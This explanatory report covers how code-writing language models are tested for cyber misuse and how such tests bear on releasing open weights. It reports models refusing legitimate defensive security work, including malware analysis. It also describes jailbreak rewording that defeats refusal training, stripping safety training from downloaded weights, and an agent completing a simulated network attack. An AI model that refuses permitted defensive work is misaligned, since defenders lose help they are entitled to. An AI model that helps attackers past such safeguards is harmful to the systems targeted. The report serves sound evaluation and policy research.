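# Testing code-writing language models for cyber misuse, and whether to release their weights

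## What the tests measure and why releasing weights matters

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Some of that text is program code, so the models can also write code, and programmers now rely on them daily. People who break into computers can use the same skill. Since 2023, developers and governments have tested how much these models would help an attacker, from Meta's Code Llama that year to Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in 2026. The results matter most when a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download a model, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

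### Models, code and attacks

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these numbers. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model in post-training. For code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as whether the program gives the correct output. They also teach the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Increasingly, developers connect the finished model to software that lets it run commands, read the error messages and try again. This makes the model an agent, which can carry out a task as well as write the code for it.

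The US standards agency NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that someone might exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. An exploit is code that uses such a weakness to make the system do what an attacker wants. Malware is harmful software. NIST's definition covers harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which includes stealing files, altering them and locking their owner out. For example, if an online shop's search box doesn't check what visitors type, the missing check is a vulnerability. Code that uses it to get onto the shop's server is an exploit, and a program the intruder leaves there to scramble the customer records is malware.

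Security teams commonly divide a cyberattack into seven stages, using a scheme from the arms company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares the tools, delivers them (often by email), uses a vulnerability to run them, installs something to maintain access, controls it remotely, and finally steals, spies or destroys. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to language models. Many test designers also draw on a more detailed public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods kept by MITRE, an American nonprofit. A test of one stage, such as writing an exploit, gives little information about the others.

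Models have quickly become able to complete more of the sequence alone. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish by itself. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It became the first AI system to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

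### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls a code-writing model dangerous or harmless may have any of four questions in mind: whether the model will comply with a harmful request, whether it can do the task, whether having it makes a given attacker more successful, and whether harm follows.

Compliance is the easiest to count. Testers give a model a fixed set of requests for harmful code, called a malicious-code benchmark, and record the refusal rate, the share of requests it declines. The rate depends heavily on how the requests are worded. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for small technical help an intruder might want, and put them to three leading models of the time in two forms. The models complied 64 to 81 percent of the time when the wording revealed a malicious purpose, and 90 to 99 percent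 of the time when it read as a neutral technical question. A system administrator could have asked many of the neutral questions for good reasons, so a model that declined them all would also refuse to help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes such false refusals at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company had to turn to downloadable models because the guardrails on leading commercial ones misclassified its analysis as an attack.

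A model that complies may still be wrong. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's study, only 33 to 55 percent of the answers to the neutral questions were correct, depending on the model. Cyber capability means what a model can do when it tries, even if it would normally refuse. Testers usually measure it with "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a small system to find a hidden string, or with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. A pass is fairly informative, but a failure is harder to interpret because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which outsiders with better supporting software reportedly got a model to do more than its pre-release tests had shown.

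Even a capable model may make no difference to a particular attacker. An expert may already have a working exploit, and a beginner may get stuck at a stage where the model can't help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into handing over passwords. Language models could write convincing phishing messages by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Writing the message was probably never the hard part, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to start using the models.

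Harm also depends on how many attackers adopt the model, whom they target, and what defenders do in the meantime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged that chat assistants posed only a moderate risk, despite their high compliance, because the assistants sped up known techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge. They were assessing the chatbots of 2024, and thought their judgement might change if a much more accurate model, without safety training, became free to download. Direct evidence of harm is hard to find. Recorded attacks can rise because AI is helping attackers or because defenders have got better at noticing attacks, and Bengio and colleagues found that it is rarely possible to tell which from incident reports.

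### Uplift and marginal risk

The third question, about a given attacker's success, has a standard measure, uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Both rates are specific to one kind of attacker and one task, so a model can give beginners a large uplift and professionals none.

A model can refuse more harmful requests than another and still give more uplift, as two invented models show. Testers put the same 100 harmful requests to each model. They also ask three groups of 100 people, similar in skill, to break into a practice network. One group uses Model A, one uses Model B, and one has no model. In the group without a model, 20 people succeed. Model A refuses only 5 of the requests, but most of its code fails to run, and anyone could have found the rest with a search engine. In its group, 20 people also succeed. Model B refuses 90 of the requests, but it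 is very good at answering ordinary-looking questions about why a program doesn't work, which is where most people had got stuck. In its group, 55 people succeed.

| | Requests refused, of 100 | Successes without the model, of 100 | Successes with the model, of 100 | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 points |
| Model B | 90 | 20 | 55 | 35 points |

Anyone who went by the refusal rate would publish Model B and hold back Model A.

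Researchers calculate uplift in different ways. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report the difference between the success rates of people with and without AI in percentage points, as in the table. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides one success rate by the other, which would give Model B an uplift of 2.75. The choice can reverse a ranking. If a model raised the success rate of complete novices from 1 percent to 4 percent, it would rank above Model B by ratio, at 4, but below it by difference, at 3 points. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), uplift is a difference in the yearly risk of harm, so the figure already includes an answer to the fourth question.

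A success rate also doesn't measure speed. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where people can do things they couldn't do before, from throughput uplift, where attackers do more of the same things, faster. If a gang could already break into every target, the table would show zero uplift even if the model cut the gang's working time by 90%. Uplift figures also become outdated quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents the challenges from the earlier trial with people, and the results changed within months.

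Marginal risk uses a different baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which a downloadable model increases the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already make possible. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in its 2024 report, also asks what a new release would add to the models that people have already downloaded. If one of those models would let 50 of the 100 people into the practice network, publishing Model B would add 5 successes per hundred, although its uplift over having no model is 35 points.

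That comparison is a fair way to avoid blaming one release for dangers that exist anyway, but the baseline needs care. An equally able closed model is somewhat less useful to an attacker if its developer can notice the misuse and cut it off. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Small increases in risk also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If ten releases in a row each raised the share of people who succeed by 5 percentage points, each could pass as a minor addition while the success rate went from 50 percent to 100. Most of the evidence also comes from models that are already out, and NTIA concedes that it gives limited help in predicting what the next one will add.

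### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Few of these models are fully open source, because developers usually withhold the training data and training code. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. With open weights, a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can study its internals, and security teams can adapt it to their own networks.

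A developer that keeps a model closed has considerable control over misuse. It can monitor what users ask for, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, reserve some abilities for vetted customers, fix a weakness for all users at once and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. CBS News reports, for example, that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

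All of those safeguards operate outside the model. Developers can also build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, or by leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Only these built-in safeguards remain with the weights after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, filters and bans among the measures that a developer permanently loses on release. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusal training, often easily.

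Model B's 90 refusals therefore offer little reassurance once its weights are public, and the 35 points of uplift are probably a minimum. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through further training. Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. It also matters whether testers examined a model or a product. A test of a product such as ChatGPT measures models combined with filters and other software, whereas someone who downloads weights gets only the model.

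A developer can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can't take them back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but people who already have the file can pass it on. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer can also publish a corrected version of an open model, but it can't make anyone install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse their spread.

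Not every attacker can use a powerful model as soon as its weights are released, because the largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Some users will rent computing time from specialised hosting companies, which know which models their customers run and could help the developer monitor use. But once one capable team has altered a model and shared it, others can download that version without repeating the work.

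A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can cite tests in which the model refused harmful requests, or tests in which it attempted attack tasks and failed. Since 2023, both kinds of result have been used to argue that a model is safe to release because it tested as harmless.

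## Code Llama and CyberSecEval: Meta's tests of its open models, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023 Meta released Code Llama, which it made by training Llama 2, its general language model, further on program code. Anyone could download the weights and use them for free in research or business. The accompanying paper included a test of requests for malicious code. Over the following year Meta expanded this test into CyberSecEval, a public suite of tests whose third version included a hacking trial with human volunteers.

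### Code Llama and the comparison with ChatGPT

Before releasing Code Llama, Meta ran three red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. All 25 testers were Meta employees, some with expertise in malware or breaking into systems. According to the paper, *Code Llama* (2023), they looked closely at requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose. For example, the model refused to help write ransomware but agreed to write a script that encrypts every file in a user's home directory. Ransomware encrypts victims' files in this way, but a laptop owner might also use such a script to protect their own data.

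Meta then selected the prompts the testers had used to try to get malicious code, some blunt and some lightly disguised, and gave them to Code Llama and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Llama 2's safety reward model scored how safe each reply looked. Code Llama's replies tended to score as safer, and the paper concludes that the Instruct versions of Code Llama, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, "are safer than ChatGPT".

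This was a rough test of compliance. The scores measured how safe the replies looked, not whether any malicious code in them would work. The scorer may also have favoured a familiar style of answer, because Meta had used it to train the chat version of Llama 2, and Code Llama – Instruct had learned partly from that chat version.

Meta nevertheless included the result in its launch announcement, *Introducing Code Llama, an AI Tool for Coding* (2023), as one of the safety measures it had taken before release. A few paragraphs later, it offered the weights. Meta argued for public release on the grounds that "the entire community can evaluate their capabilities, identify issues and fix vulnerabilities" when models are public.

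The comparison with ChatGPT did little to justify that decision, because ChatGPT was a closed model whose use OpenAI could monitor. Meta also published base versions of Code Llama without the Instruct versions' safety training. On a test of hateful text, the base model with 34 billion parameters (individual weights) gave toxic output 17.62 percent of the time, and the Instruct model of the same size did so 0.00 percent of the time. If the Instruct version refused an attacker's requests, the attacker could download the base version instead, though it would be harder to use because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

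Some of Meta's own testers had a better argument for release. They doubted that writing code was what held attackers back. One pointed out that malicious programs were easy to find on public websites and hacking forums, and that advanced malware was beyond the models of the time. If they were right, Code Llama would have posed little marginal risk even if it complied with every request. But this was an opinion, and another tester thought a model might still help low-skilled attackers by improving a script over several rounds. To find out, Meta needed to watch people attempt attacks with a model's help, which it didn't do until 2024.

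### CyberSecEval: insecure code and a thousand requests

In December 2023 Meta published a test suite that other developers could run on their own models. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) applied it to seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. Half of the suite tests for a risk to the model's own users, who may ask for ordinary code and get code with a security weakness.

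For the insecure-code half of CyberSecEval, Bhatt and colleagues wrote 189 rules to detect 50 insecure coding practices across eight programming languages. They ran the rules over a large collection of open-source code and made test prompts from the insecure lines. One version of the test gives the model the ten lines before the insecure one and has it continue, while the other gives it a plain-English instruction to write similar code. The rules then scan the model's output. A check by hand showed that they missed about a fifth of the insecure code.

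On average, 30 percent of the models' suggestions were insecure. Models that were better at coding tended to suggest insecure code more often, perhaps because they had also learned more insecure practices from their training data. These results matter to companies that use the code, but they do not measure how much a model would help an attacker.

The other half, a malicious-code benchmark, covers ten categories from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. The categories include reconnaissance, evasion (staying hidden on a system) and execution (getting the attacker's code to run). Security engineers wrote three kinds of sentence fragment: an opening such as "As a security analyst", a form of request, and an attack technique. They combined the fragments into full sentences and had a Llama model reword them for variety. This produced 100 prompts in each category, or 1,000 in all.

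Each model answered every prompt three times. A simple program first searched each answer for the wording of a refusal. If it found none, a Llama model explained what the answer would mean for an attack, and then a Code Llama model judged whether the answer was malicious. The score was the share of all answers that counted as helping an attacker.

Bhatt and colleagues checked this procedure by reading 465 answers themselves. When the procedure marked an answer as helpful to an attacker, it was right 94 percent of the time, but it caught only 84 percent of the helpful answers. On average, the models complied with 52 percent of requests (the paper's summary gives 53). If the error rates from the hand check hold for the whole set, the real figure was somewhat higher:

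0.52 × 0.94 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.58

On Meta's own benchmark, the Code Llama models complied more often than the general-purpose Llama 2 models. Four months earlier, Meta had presented Code Llama as safer than ChatGPT. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the Code Llama models were better able to do what the prompts required, and that they may have had less safety training.

It's hard to know how much weight to give such a score when deciding whether to release a model. The models complied most with requests to find or survey machines on a network, which administrators do every day. Each exchange ended after one answer, so the test didn't show whether a model could repair its code when something went wrong. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the answers would fit together into a complete attack. A model could therefore score badly and still be of no practical use to an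 intruder. The Meta models in the study were already public, so the results could inform only later releases.

### CyberSecEval 2: false refusals and exploit puzzles

The second version, *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, appeared in April 2024 with Llama 3. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) ran the 1,000 requests on a newer group of models and found that average compliance had dropped from 52 to 28 percent. They took this as a sign that developers were paying more attention to the problem. The two averages cover different sets of models, though, so the drop doesn't measure how much any one model improved.

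A developer can also lower compliance cheaply, by training a model to refuse anything that sounds like hacking, at the expense of defenders. To make this cost visible, Bhatt and colleagues introduced the false refusal rate:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused as unsafe ÷ all harmless requests in the test

CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals with a new set of prompts that sound suspicious but have a legitimate purpose, many of them related to defence. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent. Code Llama 70B, which Meta had added to the family in January 2024, refused 70 percent. Its refusal rate on malicious requests was close to those of the leading models, so it had looked like a success on that test alone.

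This tradeoff is particularly bad for an open-weight model, because honest users mostly run the model as released and encounter its refusals, whereas a determined attacker can remove the refusal training. The false refusal rate therefore helps show how much a safeguard hinders honest users, but a low rate doesn't make a model safe to publish. It shows only that the developer didn't achieve the model's other score by having it refuse everything.

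CyberSecEval 2 also added the series' first direct tests of cyber capability. A generator randomly produced small programs, typically about 100 lines long, each containing a flaw. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. Because most of the programs were new, a model couldn't recall a solution from its training data. The generator also stored a working input for each program, which proved that the flaw could be exploited.

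Most models scored zero on the SQL injection puzzles, which require slipping commands into a database query; GPT-4 solved 20 percent. Most also scored zero on basic buffer overflows, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. Models with better general coding skills did better, and Bhatt and colleagues expected scores to rise as those skills improved. They thought the models were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence for now.

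A low capability score is better evidence for release than a high refusal rate, because removing a model's refusal training doesn't give it skills it lacks. But Meta had done very little elicitation, giving the models each puzzle as a plain prompt with no tools and no chance to work in steps. Within months, Google researchers built an agent system called Naptime and got results up to 20 times better on the same benchmark, as Meta's team noted in its next paper.

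### The Llama 3 trial

The next paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024), covers Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. It reports Meta's first trial of uplift, which 62 of 141 employee volunteers completed. Half of the 62 had professional or comparable experience of breaking into systems. The paper calls the other 31 novices, but they had technical backgrounds and knew how to use a Linux terminal.

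Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different computer using the same search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model ran without moderation in an ordinary chat window, and volunteers copied text between it and their terminal. Both machines came from the "easy" range of Hack The Box, a training service. An attack had four phases: finding out what was running on the machine, spotting a possible vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining full control. The study lead checked the volunteers' reported progress against records of what they had typed.

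| Group | Volunteers | Change in phases completed with the model | Change in average time per phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 31 | 22% more | about 9 min 12 s faster |
| Experts | 31 | 6% fewer | about 1 min 44 s faster |

Neither group's result was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain differences of this size when people's performance varies so much. No novice completed all four phases on either machine. One expert found the model good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying the specific exploit to try. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

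That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. With 31 people in each group, the trial could detect only large effects, as the paper acknowledges. The novices' 22 percent might have been luck or a real gain that the trial was too small to confirm.

The order of the two hours makes the result even harder to interpret. Meta randomised which machine each person attacked first, but everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was. The test could also have understated the model's value, because some sessions ran late and left people short of time, and some volunteers let long answers finish so that the researchers would have the full text. A third group that worked both hours without the model would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

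Even so, this was the most relevant evidence for release that Meta had produced. It compared people who had the model with the same people using only a search engine, so it measured what the model added to a tool that attackers already had. The model ran unmoderated, so the result also didn't depend on safeguards that a downloader could leave out. It modestly supported the view that chatting with Llama 3 405B wouldn't greatly improve an attacker's chances in an hour's work. It couldn't show what an attacker might do in a month, or with software that let the model act on its own.

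Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3 405B acting alone in 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows server. The model was good at finding open ports and active services, but every attempt to use an exploit failed. They judged the risk of autonomous attacks low. As with the earlier puzzles, they used simple prompting, and warned that a skilled user might get better results with further training or better agent software.

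The paper's general case for release rested on marginal risk, since Llama 3 was said to carry about the same risk as comparable models. The phishing results supported this fairly well. In simulated conversations with a victim, a judge model found both GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, which was already open, significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B. The exploit results supported it less well, because Llama 3 405B scored highest of all the models tested, more than 20 percent above GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress and not a breakthrough, but Meta was still releasing the model that did best on its own exploit test.

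Meta also repeated the compliance test with a separate filter, Llama Guard 3. When the filter screened both requests and answers, it cut Llama 3 405B's harmful compliance by about half and produced a false refusal rate of 10 percent. Wan and colleagues recommended the filter to cloud companies that host the model. Like other safeguards outside the model, it can't matter much in a decision to publish weights.

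### Meta's testing and release policy in 2026

Meta has since changed both its tests and its policy. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Framework with three levels of risk. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* explains that Meta would stop developing a model rated "critical", hold back one rated "high", and consider how to release one rated "moderate". In April 2026 Meta introduced a stricter framework and launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the new framework applies to both open and closed releases, and that Meta evaluates models before and after adding safeguards.

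The tests have become much harder. For the capability section of its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta tested a version of the model without refusal training and connected it to a command line. The model solved 92.9 percent of the puzzles in Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It also reproduced 59.0 percent of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, with a single attempt at each. But it built working exploits for only 5 of 869 vulnerabilities within two hours, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Meta decided that it couldn't rule out a "high" level of cyber capability in the model before safeguards.

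Meta still uses parts of CyberSecEval in the same report. It runs the insecure-code tests and CyberSecEval 2's requests to attack the computer on which a model runs its code, and it reports false refusals. Muse Spark 1.1 resisted most attempts at misuse better than its competitors, but it refused 4.7 to 11.7 percent of legitimate security requests, depending on the type of request and the safeguards in place. None of the three competing models refused more than 2.5 percent.

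Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 through its own services because it judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Some of these safeguards work outside the model, including analysis of users' activity over long periods.

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more would follow and that the company's independent directors would get the power to approve its safety criteria for releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In October Meta published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* quotes the company's AI chief,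 Alexandr Wang, as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because other people can modify it, and that Meta said the model had passed release criteria derived from its safety framework. The July assessment of Muse Spark 1.1 couldn't have justified an open release, because it relied partly on safeguards that Meta operates itself. Users can also undo the extra training, so passing the criteria is reassuring only if the criteria limit what an altered copy could do.

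## Collections of malicious-code requests: what a refusal rate shows

CyberSecEval was an early benchmark of malicious-code requests, and many others followed. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of such requests from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The main result is usually the refusal rate, and its meaning depends on how researchers write the requests and judge the replies.

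### How researchers built and scored RMCBench

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) started from real malware to build their benchmark, *RMCBench*. They searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, for projects about malware and kept 392 that at least 200 users had starred. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised the code, and two of the researchers then corrected the summaries and removed irrelevant ones and duplicates. This left 182 descriptions that they could turn into requests for a program.

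Next they sorted the requests by wording. Eighty contained an openly malicious word, such as "virus" or "attack", and 102 described harmful behaviour without one. They made another 100 prompts by combining some of those 102 with adversarial wording, text designed to get a model to ignore its refusal training. The remaining 191 prompts supplied malicious code for the model to either fill in a missing part or translate into another programming language.

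Chen and colleagues gave all 473 prompts to two versions of ChatGPT and nine open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The 11 models produced 5,203 replies, too many to label by hand, so GPT-4 classified each one as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear.

Two researchers checked 269 of GPT-4's labels and agreed with 237. Most of the disagreements were over meaningless fragments of code, which GPT-4 tended to label harmful. GPT-4 did better on refusals, counting 65 in the sample where the researchers counted 60.

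| Type of prompt | Prompts | Mean refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a program, openly malicious wording | 80 | 60.80% |
| Write a program, no openly malicious word | 102 | 28.43% |
| Write a program, adversarial wording | 100 | 36.18% |
| Complete existing malicious code | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translate existing malicious code | 91 | 7.29% |
| All prompts | 473 | 28.71% |

The overall refusal rate of 28.71 percent depends heavily on the mix of prompts. On average, the models refused 61 percent of the 80 openly malicious requests but only 11.52 percent of the prompts with existing code. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may respond less safely when working through code. They also note that refusal training data is almost all ordinary prose.

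Adding adversarial wording lowered the refusal rate for only five of the 11 models, and the average refusal rate rose. Many of the adversarial texts had been written for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from about 23 to 4 percent. For some other models, the added text may have been a warning sign.

Code Llama refused 31 percent of all the prompts and a Llama 2 model of the same size refused 49 percent. Meta had found the same order with CyberSecEval. Chen and colleagues propose using RMCBench's data to teach models to recognise malicious code. If a developer did this, the benchmark would be a less useful test of that model, because a higher score could just reflect training on the same prompts.

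### Adversarial wording in MalwareBench

A larger study, *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly how fragile refusals are. For its benchmark, MalwareBench, experts wrote 320 requests for malicious programs, covering 29 functions in areas such as information theft and denial of service. The researchers then reworded each request with 11 published adversarial methods, which produced 3,520 prompts, and tested 29 models.

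On average, the models refused 60.93 percent of the original requests and 39.92 percent of the reworded ones. The second figure doesn't fit the paper's own breakdown, which gives 51.50 percent for code models and 41.47 percent for general ones, because an average over two groups can't be lower than both. By any of these figures, the models refused reworded requests less often. A persistent attacker would probably succeed more often than the average suggests, because only one of the 11 methods has to work.

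### Errors by automatic judges

Li and colleagues had three language models judge the replies. Averaged over the 29 tested models, the refusal rate was 45 percent with GPT-4o as judge, 63 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 41 percent with Llama 3.3. This 22-point spread is slightly larger than the 21-point drop they attribute to adversarial rewording.

Three experts labelled 300 replies to find out which judge to trust. Each reply that wasn't a refusal got a quality score from 1, for an incoherent or irrelevant answer, to 4, for a detailed answer with well-developed code that fulfils the request. GPT-4o came closest to the experts, with about 80 percent agreement when scores were grouped into 1–2 and 3–4, and 68 percent when they had to match exactly.

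Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four other judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The replies came from a general collection of harmful requests, not only ones about code. One judge was a classifier, a model trained specifically to spot harmful replies. It caught 97 percent of them, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The other three were ordinary chat models instructed to grade the replies. They rarely flagged harmless replies, but they caught only 65, 17 and 6 percent of the harmful ones.

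Those error rates greatly change the share of replies counted as harmful. By majority vote, people found about 45 percent of the 596 replies harmful. Based on Gao's results, the classifier would have labeled about 53 percent harmful, and the three chat models about 36, 8 and 3 percent. The chat models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a stronger judge such as GPT-4o should do better.

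A benchmark score therefore needs a human check that tests whether people agree with each other as well as with the judge. None of the thirteen collections in Young and Moody's review includes a standard measure of how well independent labellers agreed on what counted as a refusal.

### Requests for software and requests for explanation

Some collections also mix requests for working programs, such as "write a keylogger" (a program that records what someone types), with requests for information, such as "explain how a keylogger works". A request for information may come from a student or a defender, and an attacker who gets the explanation still has to build something with it.

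Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, counted the requests for code and for knowledge in four collections. Five language models from five companies labelled the 3,133 prompts, and each prompt was given the majority label. Every prompt from RMCBench and MalwareBench was a request for code, so mixing the two types doesn't affect their refusal rates. AdvBench, a widely reused collection of harmful requests, had 130 requests for code and 390 for knowledge. CySecBench had 695 requests for code and 1,125 for knowledge, even after a filter had selected prompts phrased like requests for code. After a final quality check, Young and Moody released 1,554 of the code requests as a prompt bank for other researchers, with 388 knowledge requests for comparison.

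Two models can have the same refusal rate and behave in opposite ways. Suppose a test has 50 requests for working code and 50 for explanations. Model C writes all the code but refuses every request for an explanation, and Model D does the reverse, so both have a refusal rate of 50%.

| | Code requests refused, of 50 | Explanation requests refused, of 50 | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 0 | 50 | 50% |
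| Model D | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The two models score alike only because the mixture of requests is even. On AdvBench's mixture, Model C would refuse 75 percent and Model D 25 percent. On RMCBench, which has only code requests, Model C would refuse none of the requests and Model D would refuse all of them. A developer could therefore make either model look safer by choosing which collection to test it on.

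Real coding models may behave more like Model C. In their review, Young and Moody mention their own unpublished study, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but wrote the corresponding code much more readily. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

Young and Moody consider the code more dangerous because it is ready to use. That seems right for a beginner who wants a simple tool. For someone who already has malware that doesn't work, a good explanation of the fault could be more useful than a new program. Separate refusal rates for the two kinds of request would at least let readers see which kind a model refuses.

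The labels look fairly stable. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) expanded the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight collections, including 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests. They replaced four of the five judges, and the new panel gave the same label to 94 percent of the 3,133 earlier prompts. But both panels consisted of language models, and Young and Moody haven't formally compared the labels with human judgement.

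### Whether the code works, and whether attackers already have it

Even a collection of only code requests measures just a model's willingness to comply, unless someone runs the code. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the programs in the models' replies would compile or run, because checking by hand would have been slow and prone to error.

MalwareBench's quality scores show how much this can matter. CodeGen-Multi, a small code model with 350 million parameters, gave something other than a refusal to 57 percent of the prompts, according to GPT-4o. Its average score was 0.63 with refusals counted as zero, so the average for the other replies was:

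0.63 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.1

The smaller model refused 43 percent of the prompts, but nearly all of its apparent compliance was incoherent or irrelevant. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, refused 25 percent, and its other replies scored about 3.4 on average. The refusal rates alone give little idea of this difference. However, a score of 4 means only that a judge found the code convincing, not that anyone ran it.

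A few studies have also run the code that models write. Young and Moody's review describes JAWS-Bench, which gave 182 of RMCBench's requests to coding agents and then tried to run the results. The agents accepted 61 percent of the requests on average, but the code ran from start to finish in only 27 percent of cases. *ORCAGen* (2026) presents a defensive system that misleads malware. To test it, the researchers had language models write sample malware, ran it in a controlled environment and checked whether it worked as intended. Reliability varied substantially between models and tasks. Compliance rates can therefore overstate the practical threat, though by less as models get better at coding. According to Young and Moody, tests with another collection, RedCode, showed that more capable models wrote more effective harmful software.

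Working code may still add nothing to what an attacker already has. RMCBench's requests come from malware on a public website, so a model that fulfils one may only reproduce code the attacker could have downloaded. In the completion prompts, the missing part averaged 3.8 lines, and in the translation prompts the user already had the entire program. This makes the low refusal rates on these prompts less alarming, though a translation could help someone run the malware on a different system. Neither RMCBench nor MalwareBench includes a comparison with people working without a model, so neither measures uplift.

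### Requests that defenders also make

The collections count every refusal as a success, but in security work the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. A defender who finds malware on a server needs to know how it stays there after a restart, and so does someone writing malware.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tests how models treat real defenders, using 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall, including vague answers that avoided usable detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work, at 43.8 percent for securing systems against attack and 34.3 percent for analysing malware.

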